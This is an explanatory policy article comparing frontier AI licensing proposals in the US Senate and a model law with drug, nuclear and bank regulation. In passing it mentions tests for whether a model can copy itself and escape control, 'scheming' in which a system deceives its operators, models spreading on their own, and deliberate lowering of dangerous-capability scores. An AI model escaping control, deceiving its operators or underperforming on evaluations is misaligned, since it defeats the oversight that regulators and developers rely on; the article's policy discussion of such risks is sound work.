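# Frontier AI Proposals That Combine Licensing with Continuing Supervision

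## How drug, nuclear and bank regulators combine approval with supervision

Frontier AI licensing would require developers of the most capable AI models to get government permission to train or release them, and would keep those developers under official oversight afterward. Legislators, scholars and officials have drafted versions of it since 2023. Many of the drafts draw on older systems in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors, and bank regulators examine banks. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell observed that comparisons with the FDA had mostly relied on vague metaphor, which they found understandable at the start of a debate but a poor basis for policy.

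A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models usually cost a great deal to develop, and people can use them for harmful as well as useful purposes. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so drafters often use a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies. A developer can estimate this amount before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and as training methods improve, developers can build more capable models with the same amount of it. A threshold that covered only the leading models in one year may cover ordinary ones a few years later, or miss a dangerous model trained with less computation.

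### What a gate does and what supervision does

An *approval gate* is a point at which a developer needs an authority's agreement before it can train, release or export a model. A *license* is conditional government permission to carry on an activity, and the government can suspend or revoke it. An authority could use a gate without a lasting license by approving one model for release and having no further contact with its developer. It could also license a developer without reviewing any particular model. *Supervision* is continuing oversight by officials who can demand information, inspect, and order corrections.

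Carpenter and Ezell use *approval regulation* to mean a system in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. A system with only one of these parts is weaker. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance, required developers of certain models to report test results, but no official's permission depended on those results. The two parts also strengthen each other. The regulator probably sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more, and in the way the regulator prefers. On this account, most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments before the official decision, and little comes from the decision itself.

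In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Wills describes supervision as having two parts, strong powers to gather information and discretion over what to do with it. Supervisors can read a company's internal risk assessments, sit in on meetings and interview staff at any level. They can respond with anything from informal advice to delaying a launch. Wills thinks this suits a field where companies know more than officials and the gravest risks are still speculative, because officials can build up expertise before anyone writes rigid rules. Wills also warns that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and that firms may not know how to comply. Supervisors can grow deferential to an industry that pays far better than the government does, and the secrets they collect make them a target for hackers.

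A proposal might combine approval with supervision because approval can prevent harm before anyone is hurt, but officials deciding whether to grant it know only what the tests have shown. The last and largest round of drug trials before approval usually enrolls between several hundred and about 3,000 people. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has roughly a three in four chance of including no such deaths. Once a million patients have taken the drug, about a hundred will have died of it. Officials who collect reports from doctors then have a good chance of seeing the pattern, but only after people have died. A larger trial would be more likely to reveal the danger before approval, but it would keep the drug from everyone else for longer.

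The power to approve new products also gives a regulator leverage over the companies it supervises. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from their old ones, so even a very profitable company needs future approvals and has reason to behave well with the regulator. A supervisor with no future approvals to grant has less leverage. Even the scheme that Wills favors, which is mainly about supervision, starts from a legal ban on activities such as training above a compute threshold unless the developer submits to oversight. This is also an entry requirement, though a minimal one, because the developer has to accept supervision but doesn't have to pass a test.

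### Drugs

US law bars companies from shipping an unapproved drug across state lines. A company usually wants to supply doctors in many states for its trials, so it has to request an exemption through an *investigational new drug application*. According to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, the company must supply animal studies, manufacturing information and detailed plans for the human trials. The agency then has 30 days for an initial review. If it cannot confirm that the risk to participants is reasonable, it imposes a *clinical hold*, which keeps a trial from starting, or stops one already under way, until the company has dealt with the problem. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, generally in healthy people. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients.

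The results go into a *new drug application*, which can run to 15 sections. FDA reviewers ask whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether the label is right, and whether the manufacturer can keep the drug's strength and purity constant. Panels of outside experts may advise the agency, but their advice is not binding. According to the Hemophilia Federation of America's *What is a Drug, as Defined by the FDA?*, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review, and it inspects the factory before either approving the drug or sending a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies.

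After approving a drug, the FDA can order further trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, require a new warning on the label or take the drug off the market. In one arrangement, the agency explicitly accepts less evidence before approval in exchange for duties afterward. A drug for a serious illness that has no existing therapy can win approval based on a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory finding or physical sign that probably predicts a benefit to patients but doesn't directly measure it. The company must then keep testing the drug, and if the benefit fails to appear, the FDA can withdraw it more easily than usual.

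### Reactors

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes more than one way to license a nuclear plant. Under the older one, a company needs a construction permit to build the plant and then an operating license to run it. For each, the company submits a safety analysis report that covers the design, hypothetical accidents, and the features that would prevent or limit them. NRC staff check the report against the regulations and write their own evaluation. An independent committee of advisers also gives its opinion to the agency's five commissioners, and members of the public can contest an application at a hearing.

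The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also issue a *combined license*, which authorizes both construction and operation of a reactor. Before construction begins, the license specifies inspections and tests and the criteria for passing them. The operator can start the reactor only after the NRC verifies that the finished plant has met those criteria. A company can get a site approved before it has chosen a design, or a standard design certified before it has a site. Opponents cannot reopen questions settled in those approvals when a company later applies for a combined license.

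These approval steps have been slow, partly because hearings over disputed points often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes an October 2026 rule that lets a hearing begin while the technical review is still under way. The NRC aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. The rule does not change the safety standards that applicants must meet.

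Once a plant is running, the NRC keeps at least two *resident inspectors* at the site, who live nearby and work there every day. They read logbooks in the control room, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have concerns. They report serious problems to the operator and to their own managers, who consider enforcement. To keep inspectors independent, the agency discourages them from socializing with plant staff and limits each posting to seven years.

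The NRC's judgment of how much inspection a plant needs changes over time. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) kept the two resident inspectors but cut the hours of baseline inspection, the routine minimum that every plant receives, by an estimated 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* attributes the cut to 25 years of records that pointed to improving performance, and to areas that took up a great deal of inspectors' time while yielding very few findings. Continuing supervision let the agency draw on records that no official could have had at the construction stage. However, the same reform will lead inspectors to document fewer findings of very low significance, so there will be less evidence for the next adjustment. According to gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, a further proposal from September 2026 would reduce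 routine reporting by operators and change how the agency imposes new requirements on existing plants.

### Banks

A company that wants to run a national bank needs a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury. The OCC's handbook for examiners, *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), calls for an examination at least 14 days before the bank opens, though officials may waive it. Within six months of opening, examiners return to check whether the bank is meeting the conditions of its charter and making progress on its business plan. They carry out a full examination within the first year, and the special conditions last at least three years.

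Regulators then conduct a full examination every 12 months for as long as the bank exists, or every 18 months if it is a smaller bank with plenty of capital and good ratings. They monitor the bank between examinations. In September 2026, after Congress changed the law, the agencies raised the size limit for the 18-month interval from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets, according to the OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026).

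Examiners give each bank a set of ratings known as CAMELS, for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating can bring closer scrutiny or enforcement and can affect a merger, according to Hall (2026), *FFIEC proposes first major CAMELS overhaul in 30 years*. More than 8,500 institutions receive these ratings, which Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) describes as highly confidential. Rules also restrict the disclosure of examination reports and supervisory letters, although two agencies proposed in 2026 to allow some disclosure without prior permission, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026). Secrecy probably makes bankers more candid, and it keeps a bad rating from causing a panic among a weak bank's depositors. It also leaves outsiders with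 little way to judge the supervisors' work until a bank fails.

When examiners find a deficient practice, they can issue a *matter requiring attention*, which tells the bank's management to fix it. Regulators can go further with formal enforcement actions and fines, against individuals as well as the bank. Much depends on what counts as an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase that long had no fixed definition. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, defined it in an August 2026 rule. The law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) summarizes the test: a practice must depart from accepted standards of prudence and must also threaten material financial harm to the bank or the insurance fund, or have already done damage. Banks gain predictability, which Wills worries supervision lacks, but examiners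 may lose some room to act on bad management that has not yet endangered a bank's finances.

### Where the weight falls, and what the license covers

All three regimes already combine approval with supervision, but in different proportions. Drug regulators put most of their effort into the years before approval, while bank regulators put most of theirs into the decades after a bank receives its charter. Nuclear regulators put substantial effort into both stages, which may partly explain their reputation for slowness.

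The three regulators also license different things. For drugs, the *regulated unit*, the thing a rule applies to, is the molecule more than the firm that makes it. FDA chemists check that the company can produce the same stable compound every time, because otherwise nobody would know what patients in the trials had taken. A company with twenty approved drugs still needs a separate approval for the next one. A reactor license covers a facility with a particular design on a particular site, and other rules determine which later changes need new permission. A bank's charter covers the firm. The bank can introduce a new kind of loan without a new charter, so its examiners must keep up with what it does.

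Any of these approaches could apply to a frontier AI developer. A model version looks like a product, and a very large training run, with the data center that houses it, looks a bit like a facility. The company itself may matter more than either, because it can keep changing its models after release and can use them internally before the public hears of them. Approving each model version requires someone to decide when an update has produced a different model. Licensing the developer reduces that problem, but a license for a well-run company is weak evidence that its next model is safe.

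### Five questions for any AI proposal

A proposal to apply these methods to frontier AI has to specify what triggers the approval requirement, who decides, what evidence they use, what supervision continues after approval, and what sanctions apply.

Drug, nuclear and bank regulators require approval before the first human trial, the start of construction and the opening of a bank, respectively, all of which are hard to hide. For AI, the possible triggers include a training run above a compute threshold, a public release and an export. Requiring approval before training is early enough to prevent any harm from the model, but there is no model yet to test. Requiring it before release gives officials a finished model to examine, but the developer may already have been using it internally for months. Wills considers the ability to discover such internal use one of the main advantages of supervision.

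Drugs, reactors and banks each have a standing regulator with its own expert staff. AI proposals variously give this role to a new agency, an existing department or private bodies under government license. Any of these would have to compete with AI developers for staff.

Drug, nuclear and bank regulators rely on different kinds of evidence. The FDA relies on experiments, which work well partly because regulators know which harms to look for, such as liver damage. The NRC cannot cause a meltdown to test a reactor, so it relies heavily on analysis of accidents that have not occurred. Bank examiners review a bank's financial records and question its staff. An AI regulator might ask for tests of a model's abilities, access to the company's records, or a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case is closest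 to the NRC's method.

After approval, a regulator may require nothing more, or it may require incident reports or further studies, or place officials on the premises. The accelerated route for drugs is a useful model because the less a company has shown before approval, the more it must do afterwards.

Regulators need sanctions of varying severity, because a regulator that could only revoke a license would probably hesitate to do it to a company on which millions of customers depend. Bank supervisors can start with a private instruction to management and work up to fines, and the FDA can pause one trial without affecting the rest of a company's business. Some sanctions also work only if the product can still be withdrawn. If a developer has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy, revoking its license can block its future releases but leaves the existing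 copies in use.

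## Licensing proposals in the US Senate, 2023 to 2025

On May 16, 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Altman and Marcus asked for licensing. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

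### What the witnesses asked for

According to the *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they had the power. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted each model to pass tests before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and he wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread release, an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and more funding for AI safety research.

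Altman and Marcus both wanted approval and supervision together, but they proposed different triggers for the approval requirement. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest rule to write, though Congress would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred to list capabilities that would require approval, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Marcus based his trigger on how many people would use the product. He thought a company might release a system to one million or ten million people, but not to a hundred million without outside review, because a smaller release could expose problems sooner. In written answers after the hearing, Marcus (2023) compared such a review to clinical trials. A threshold based on users works for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since the harm grows roughly with the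 number of users, but it works less well for a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, because one user is enough to cause the harm.

Altman and Marcus also proposed different standards of proof. Altman's agency would check a model against specific tests. Marcus wanted the developer to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists to judge it. A developer can prepare for known tests, but they cover only dangers somebody has already thought of. A safety case can cover more, but it depends on the reviewers' judgment.

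Altman's position was milder than it sounded in the exchange with Kennedy. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks), not for models with current capabilities. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) recommended "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Registration may only require developers to tell the government what they are building, so his wording allowed for a system in which officials could not refuse permission.

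Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI models to nuclear plants, which require a license to build. He proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licenses, and Altman agreed. IBM's Montgomery disagreed. Her company wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones, and to build on existing agencies. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some AI tools might need a license.

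Hawley and Blumenthal, the two senators who later drafted the framework, also had doubts about creating an agency. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, warned that companies would "run circles" around a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

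### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal is a one-page outline of what a law should do. Its first part proposes a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

Companies would have to register with this body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. GPT-4 would be covered because of its broad abilities, while even a small and simple facial recognition model would be covered because of how people use it. The senators had in effect combined Altman's approach with IBM's. An agency covering both kinds of model would need two kinds of expertise and would probably oversee many more companies than one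 that dealt only with frontier models.

To get a license, a developer would register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over how it collects and uses data), and reporting of adverse incidents. These conditions mostly concern the company's procedures, so the license resembles a bank charter more than a drug approval. A company that maintained these programs might be able to release its next model without applying again. However, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), took the framework to mean licenses for individual models. The framework's wording allows both readings.

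The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses and would cooperate with other enforcers. The senators suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general the same enforcement powers. The body would also monitor AI's technical progress and economic effects, including on employment. Strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff would guard against industry control and against officials moving between the agency and the companies. These rules addressed Hawley's worry about capture, at least in principle, but the outline has no budget or staffing plan to address Blumenthal's worry about resources.

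The proposal provides for limited supervision after licensing. Since a license would depend on "maintaining" the four programs, developers would have to keep them running and keep reporting incidents. The oversight body would publish a database of models and significant incidents for consumers and researchers. But the audit clause mentions only companies *seeking* licenses, so a company that already had one could argue that the clause does not let the oversight body audit it again.

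The other four parts of the framework concern legal liability, exports, transparency, and protections for consumers and children. Hawley's preference for lawsuits carried over into the liability part. People could sue when an AI system violated their privacy or civil rights or caused other recognized harm, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. Lawsuits would add a check after release that didn't depend on how actively the agency enforced the rules.

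The outline sets no threshold for "sophisticated". It requires a testing program but has no standard for the results and no rule that bad results would block a release. It doesn't specify whether a company needs its license before training a model or only before releasing it. It also doesn't mention revoking a license, although Graham and Altman had agreed that an agency should have that power.

The framework's supporters noticed some of these gaps. The Center for AI Policy asked for specific thresholds that would change as algorithms became more efficient, and for a fast exemption for systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detection software. It also wanted the licensing body to examine a developer's technical safeguards, its protection against theft, and the model's dangerous capabilities. The Georgetown research center CSET raised the more basic point that Congress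 would first have to define AI safety, responsibility and harm. Until it did, officials would have no standard for judging an application.

Blumenthal told a reporter that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. He and Hawley introduced their bill on testing advanced AI almost two years after that date, and it did not include licensing. In the meantime, a different group of senators had drafted a narrower bill that included the power to stop a release.

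### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

On December 19, 2024, the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and the independent Angus King introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official with national security experience. It would authorize $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service pay rules. The Energy Department, the National Security Agency and six other agencies would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill addressed staffing more seriously than the 2023 framework did, though $50 million is small compared with the cost of developing frontier models.

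The bill would cover models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations and are either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cyber operations. Every two years the Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to this definition based on what models could do, but only Congress could make them. The definition is also limited to a model that "is accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this would exclude models awaiting their first release, which the office is supposed to review, because nobody outside the company can access them yet. The sponsors plainly didn't intend that, but the wording would have needed to be fixed.

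The office designs an evaluation of whether a model increases chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The evaluation compares the model against a *baseline risk*, which is a person's ability to create such a threat without a frontier model. A developer that wants to release a model runs the evaluation itself, then notifies the office and submits the results. The head of the office may then open a review, which must end within 90 days of the notice's acceptance. Reviewers score the results against a standard rubric and can demand more material. If they find that the model poses national security risks that haven't been sufficiently mitigated, the head of the office can prohibit its release. The developer gets an explanation and can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

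Under this scheme, the developer can go ahead without approval unless officials object. This resembles the FDA's 30-day check before a human trial, where the company proceeds unless the agency objects, more than the agency's decision on a finished drug. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to wait for the 90 days to pass. It bars the release of a model that the office has already prohibited, so a company could perhaps release a model the day after giving notice. The Secretary could probably close this gap, because the bill allows regulations that set timelines for the developer's duties.

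The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the company runs the government's tests unsupervised and reports its own results. Reviewers can ask for additional materials, which might reveal a careless or dishonest evaluation, but the bill does not provide for government testers to run the model themselves.

Some duties would continue outside the review. Developers would have to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and for *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and report on their compliance. The office could also set up ways to verify the cybersecurity measures. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to check the identity of their foreign customers. Owners of the largest data centers would have to report where those centers are. This requirement would apply only to centers with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second.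 A center of that size would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days at full speed, but would take longer in practice.

But the office has little role after a model is released. Developers have no duty to report incidents, and officials have no express power to recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. The power to prohibit release begins with a notice from someone who is about to release a model, so it is hard to see how officials could use it on one already released.

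A person who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. For other violations, the office could fine a company up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A leading developer might accept that as a cost of doing business, so the prison term is probably the stronger deterrent.

The Center for AI Policy, in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, called the bill the first federal legislation to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. The bill had almost no time to pass, because that Congress ended about two weeks after its introduction. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) as defunct.

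### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Altman and other executives urged a hands-off approach. Tech Policy Press, in its *Transcript* of the session, described this as a notable shift from two years before. President Trump was also moving away from his predecessor's focus on safety, FedScoop reported in *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Hawley and Blumenthal nevertheless introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29.

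Their bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for every AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the system is for. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted it. Developers would have to take part in the program and hand over their code, training data, model weights and design details on request. The department would test systems, partly in secret, with testers as skilled as real attackers. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks.

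Nobody could release a covered system without taking part in the program. However, a developer could still release a model that performed very badly in the tests, because the bill sets no passing grade and gives the department no power to refuse. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, this is required testing without approval. The Romney bill had the opposite weakness, because it gave officials the power to refuse but left the testing to the developer. The Energy Department would have far better evidence than those officials, but no direct way to act on it.

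The department might be able to delay a model's release indirectly by repeatedly asking the developer for more information, probably until the developer took it to court. The bill sets no deadline for the tests, and a developer that hasn't supplied what the department asked for is out of compliance and can't release its model. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary published on an industrial security blog, noted that the bill gives the department no formal authority to regulate developers. It still called the combination of compulsory information and penalties "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was bound to grow into active regulation. It also noted that the bill provides no new funding, the problem Blumenthal had warned about in 2023.

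The tests are supposed to estimate the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". This covers loss of human control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and *scheming*, in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or healthy labor markets. Some of the definitions are very loose. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked for three would count. The department would have to narrow this definition before it could measure anything useful.

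The duty to supply information does not end when a model is released, so officials could keep asking about a model that the public was already using. They could not order the developer to change it or take it down. The bill defines adverse incidents at length but does not require developers to report them. The penalty for refusing to take part, or for releasing a system without doing so, is a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no prison term. The Romney bill had made the same figure a maximum.

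The bill treats licensing only as something to study. The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The program would also draw up options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including possible nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

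LegisLetter, a bill-tracking site, lists the latest action on S. 2938 as its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Other bills from 2026 address the power to stop a model, which S. 2938 lacks.

### Fewer harms and less supervision

The table compares the framework and the two bills on the five questions that any AI approval scheme has to answer.

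| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the requirement? | Developing a "sophisticated" general-purpose model or one for high-risk uses; no numerical threshold | Releasing a model trained with over 10^26 operations that is general-purpose or specialized in certain dangerous fields | Releasing any model trained with over 10^26 operations |
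| Who decides? | A new independent body | An office in the Commerce Department, with appeal to the Secretary | The Energy Department runs tests, but has no power to refuse a release |
| On what evidence? | Registered information, audits, and the developer's safety programs | The developer's own results on an evaluation designed by the government | Government tests, with access to code, data and weights |
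| What supervision continues? | Safety programs, incident reporting and a public database | Reports on red-teaming and cybersecurity | Information on request, for as long as the program lasts |
| What sanctions apply? | Enforcement by the body and private lawsuits; no stated grounds for revocation | Ban on release, fines of up to $1 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison | Fines of at least $1 million a day, and no release while out of compliance |

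At the 2023 hearing, senators spent much of their time on election misinformation, jobs, privacy and musicians' copyrights. The framework that followed still covered deepfakes, children's use of AI and facial recognition. A year later, Senator Hassan's office described the Romney bill, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, as dealing "exclusively" with extreme threats to national security. The bill would forbid the review office to require tests for anything else, so a model could not fail the review for discriminating against loan applicants or spreading false medical advice.

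Both bills also covered a narrower range of models than the framework, which gave GPT-4 and facial recognition as examples. They dropped facial recognition as a category, and outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at roughly a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. If those estimates are right, neither bill would have covered either example.

The Romney bill is the only one of the three proposals with a stated test for refusing a model. This may be because it covers the fewest harms, which made a standard for approval easier to write. The standard could be based on whether a model makes a chemical or biological attack easier than it would be without the model, which is difficult to measure but is a definite question. Nobody has a comparable baseline for harm to democracy or to the job market.

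The 2025 bill partly reversed the narrowing. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written for an advocacy group, summarized the bill as testing for weaponization and loss of control. Hawley gave civil liberties and labor protections as much prominence as national security in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). But the bill addresses those broader concerns only through measurements and reports, and it omits the framework's consumer rights, such as human review of important decisions.

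Compared with the 2023 framework, the two bills weakened supervision more than testing. The Energy Department would have a strong power to demand information, and its tests would amount to a kind of inspection. The Commerce office could do some checks on cybersecurity and ask for materials during a review. Neither agency could order a developer to fix a released model, and neither bill kept the incident reporting that the 2023 framework had made a condition of the license. Marcus had asked for an agency that could recall products, but the bills gave officials no express power to do so, even if they learned of a dangerous flaw after release.

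## The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model law with permits and emergency powers

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote a complete licensing bill while senators were still working from a one-page framework. The group put the bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), online in March 2024 as *model legislation*, meaning a bill that members of Congress can introduce or borrow from. In the group's *Release* (2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with catastrophic risks and that the government must be able to step in quickly in an emergency.

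Much of the debate that followed was about what the bill contained. The blogger Zvi, in *RTFB*, went through it clause by clause and broadly supported it, with many complaints about details. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute attacked it in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, and Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, called the attack deeply misleading.

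### The agency and the tiers

The Act would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. Senior staff could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer within the past three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, so the agency could pay 150% of the usual base salary for many posts. Chilson objects that fines and fees would fund the agency, which would give it a reason to levy them.

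The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | Which systems fall into it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those trained with under 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At first, those trained with 10^24 operations or more that don't belong in a higher tier | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop and report if scores get too high |
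| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high concern | The agency writes the definition within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency writes within 30 months |

The 10^24 threshold is a hundredth of the one in the later Senate bills, and many ordinary models now exceed it. But a developer that crosses it only has to register and keep testing. If a medium-concern system scores 80% on any of several benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, the developer has to stop training and the system moves up a tier. Letting test results help decide who needs a permit is better than tying the permit directly to compute, which is a crude proxy, but it gives developers a motive to score badly. Deliberately lowering a score would be a misdemeanor, which Zvi considers too lenient.

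For the top tier, the agency would consider whether a developer has mathematical proof that its system is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as people intend. It would also consider whether the system is inherently unable to help make weapons of mass destruction. Zvi doubts that any system in this tier could meet these criteria. If none could, the tier would amount to a ban, and Congress would have left the agency to decide where the ban begins.

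Chilson wrote that the Act would govern even weather forecasting, and Green-Lowe replied that it explicitly exempts such systems. On Zvi's reading, their makers would still have to apply, but only with a fast-track form of less than two pages.

### Four permits for one model

A high-concern system needs separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment. The hardware permit covers a specific installation, as a reactor license does. The deployment permit covers a final model version and a specific set of users, which is a bit like approving a drug for certain patients.

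Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model that it expects to outperform everything on the market. Officials would score the company's cybersecurity, protection against physical theft and checks on customers when it applied for a hardware permit. If it later expanded its computing cluster substantially, it would have to apply again.

To get a training permit, the company would have to specify the model's maximum intended capabilities, explain why they would be safe, and offer a theory that predicts how they will develop. It would also have to commit to a compute budget and a schedule, and plan how to respond if the model departs from the predictions, including by halting the run and telling the government. Officials can judge a forecast before training starts and later check the model against it. But such forecasts are poor, and the Center for AI Policy itself wrote in 2023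 that leading companies struggle to predict when new skills will emerge.

Once the model exists, the company would need a permit to keep the weights and another to deploy the model. To get the deployment permit, it would have to provide evidence that the model is robustly aligned under plausible conditions, and a plan to monitor it and shut it down if necessary. Officials would also consider whether the model could help with bioweapons or hacking, speed up AI research, or survive and spread on its own.

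If the company wanted to publish the weights, it would do badly on most of these criteria, because it could not monitor the copies or stop users from training away the safeguards. The Act still requires the agency to weigh the benefits of open release and forbids it to refuse automatically. Zvi finds this incoherent because, in his view, no reasonable scoring could allow the release of weights for a model dangerous enough to belong in this tier.

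Three randomly chosen human officials, called "AI Judges", decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. They have 60 days to approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions, though the Act anticipates that the agency may lack the capacity to meet this deadline. A company that waited for each permit before applying for the next could spend eight months on the reviews alone. If refused, it could go to an appeal board with a fixed membership, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Zvi thinks these appeals protect against the wrong mistake, since they give a company several chances to overturn a refusal. But he also quotes another reader, Jules Robins, who noted that a second official inside the agency would have legal standing to challenge an administrator who was not cautious enough.

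The Act doesn't set a passing score, and the agency would write the scoring rules and update them at least once a year. The factors include the applicant's reputation and its willingness to carry out its plans. A company's past conduct is evidence about its future conduct, especially where officials have to rely on its promises. But a company could spend a lot of money without knowing what would be enough to pass, and officials could use the reputation score to shut out newcomers or a company that had annoyed them.

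### When an approved model turns out to be dangerous

Suppose the company gets its deployment permit, and six months later its staff discover that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company's permit application included plans for detecting and reporting incidents and for shutting the model down. If the panel made those plans conditions of the permit, knowingly ignoring them would be a felony, and the Act's felonies carry 10 to 25 years in prison. But a repair that substantially changed the model would need a new permit, so the company might have to withdraw the model while a panel considered the safer version.

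Anyone the virus harmed could sue the developer. The Act would give developers a duty of care toward the public and impose *strict liability*, under which a victim doesn't have to prove negligence, with an exception for honest error. A victim could recover the full amount from the developer even if a terrorist shared the blame. In 2023 the Center for AI Policy had proposed strict liability only when tangible damage exceeded $100 million. It reasoned that any detailed standard of care would become outdated within a few years.

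If the danger were imminent, the President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or halt all frontier development. Chilson adds that guards could remove people from buildings and that officials could destroy equipment.

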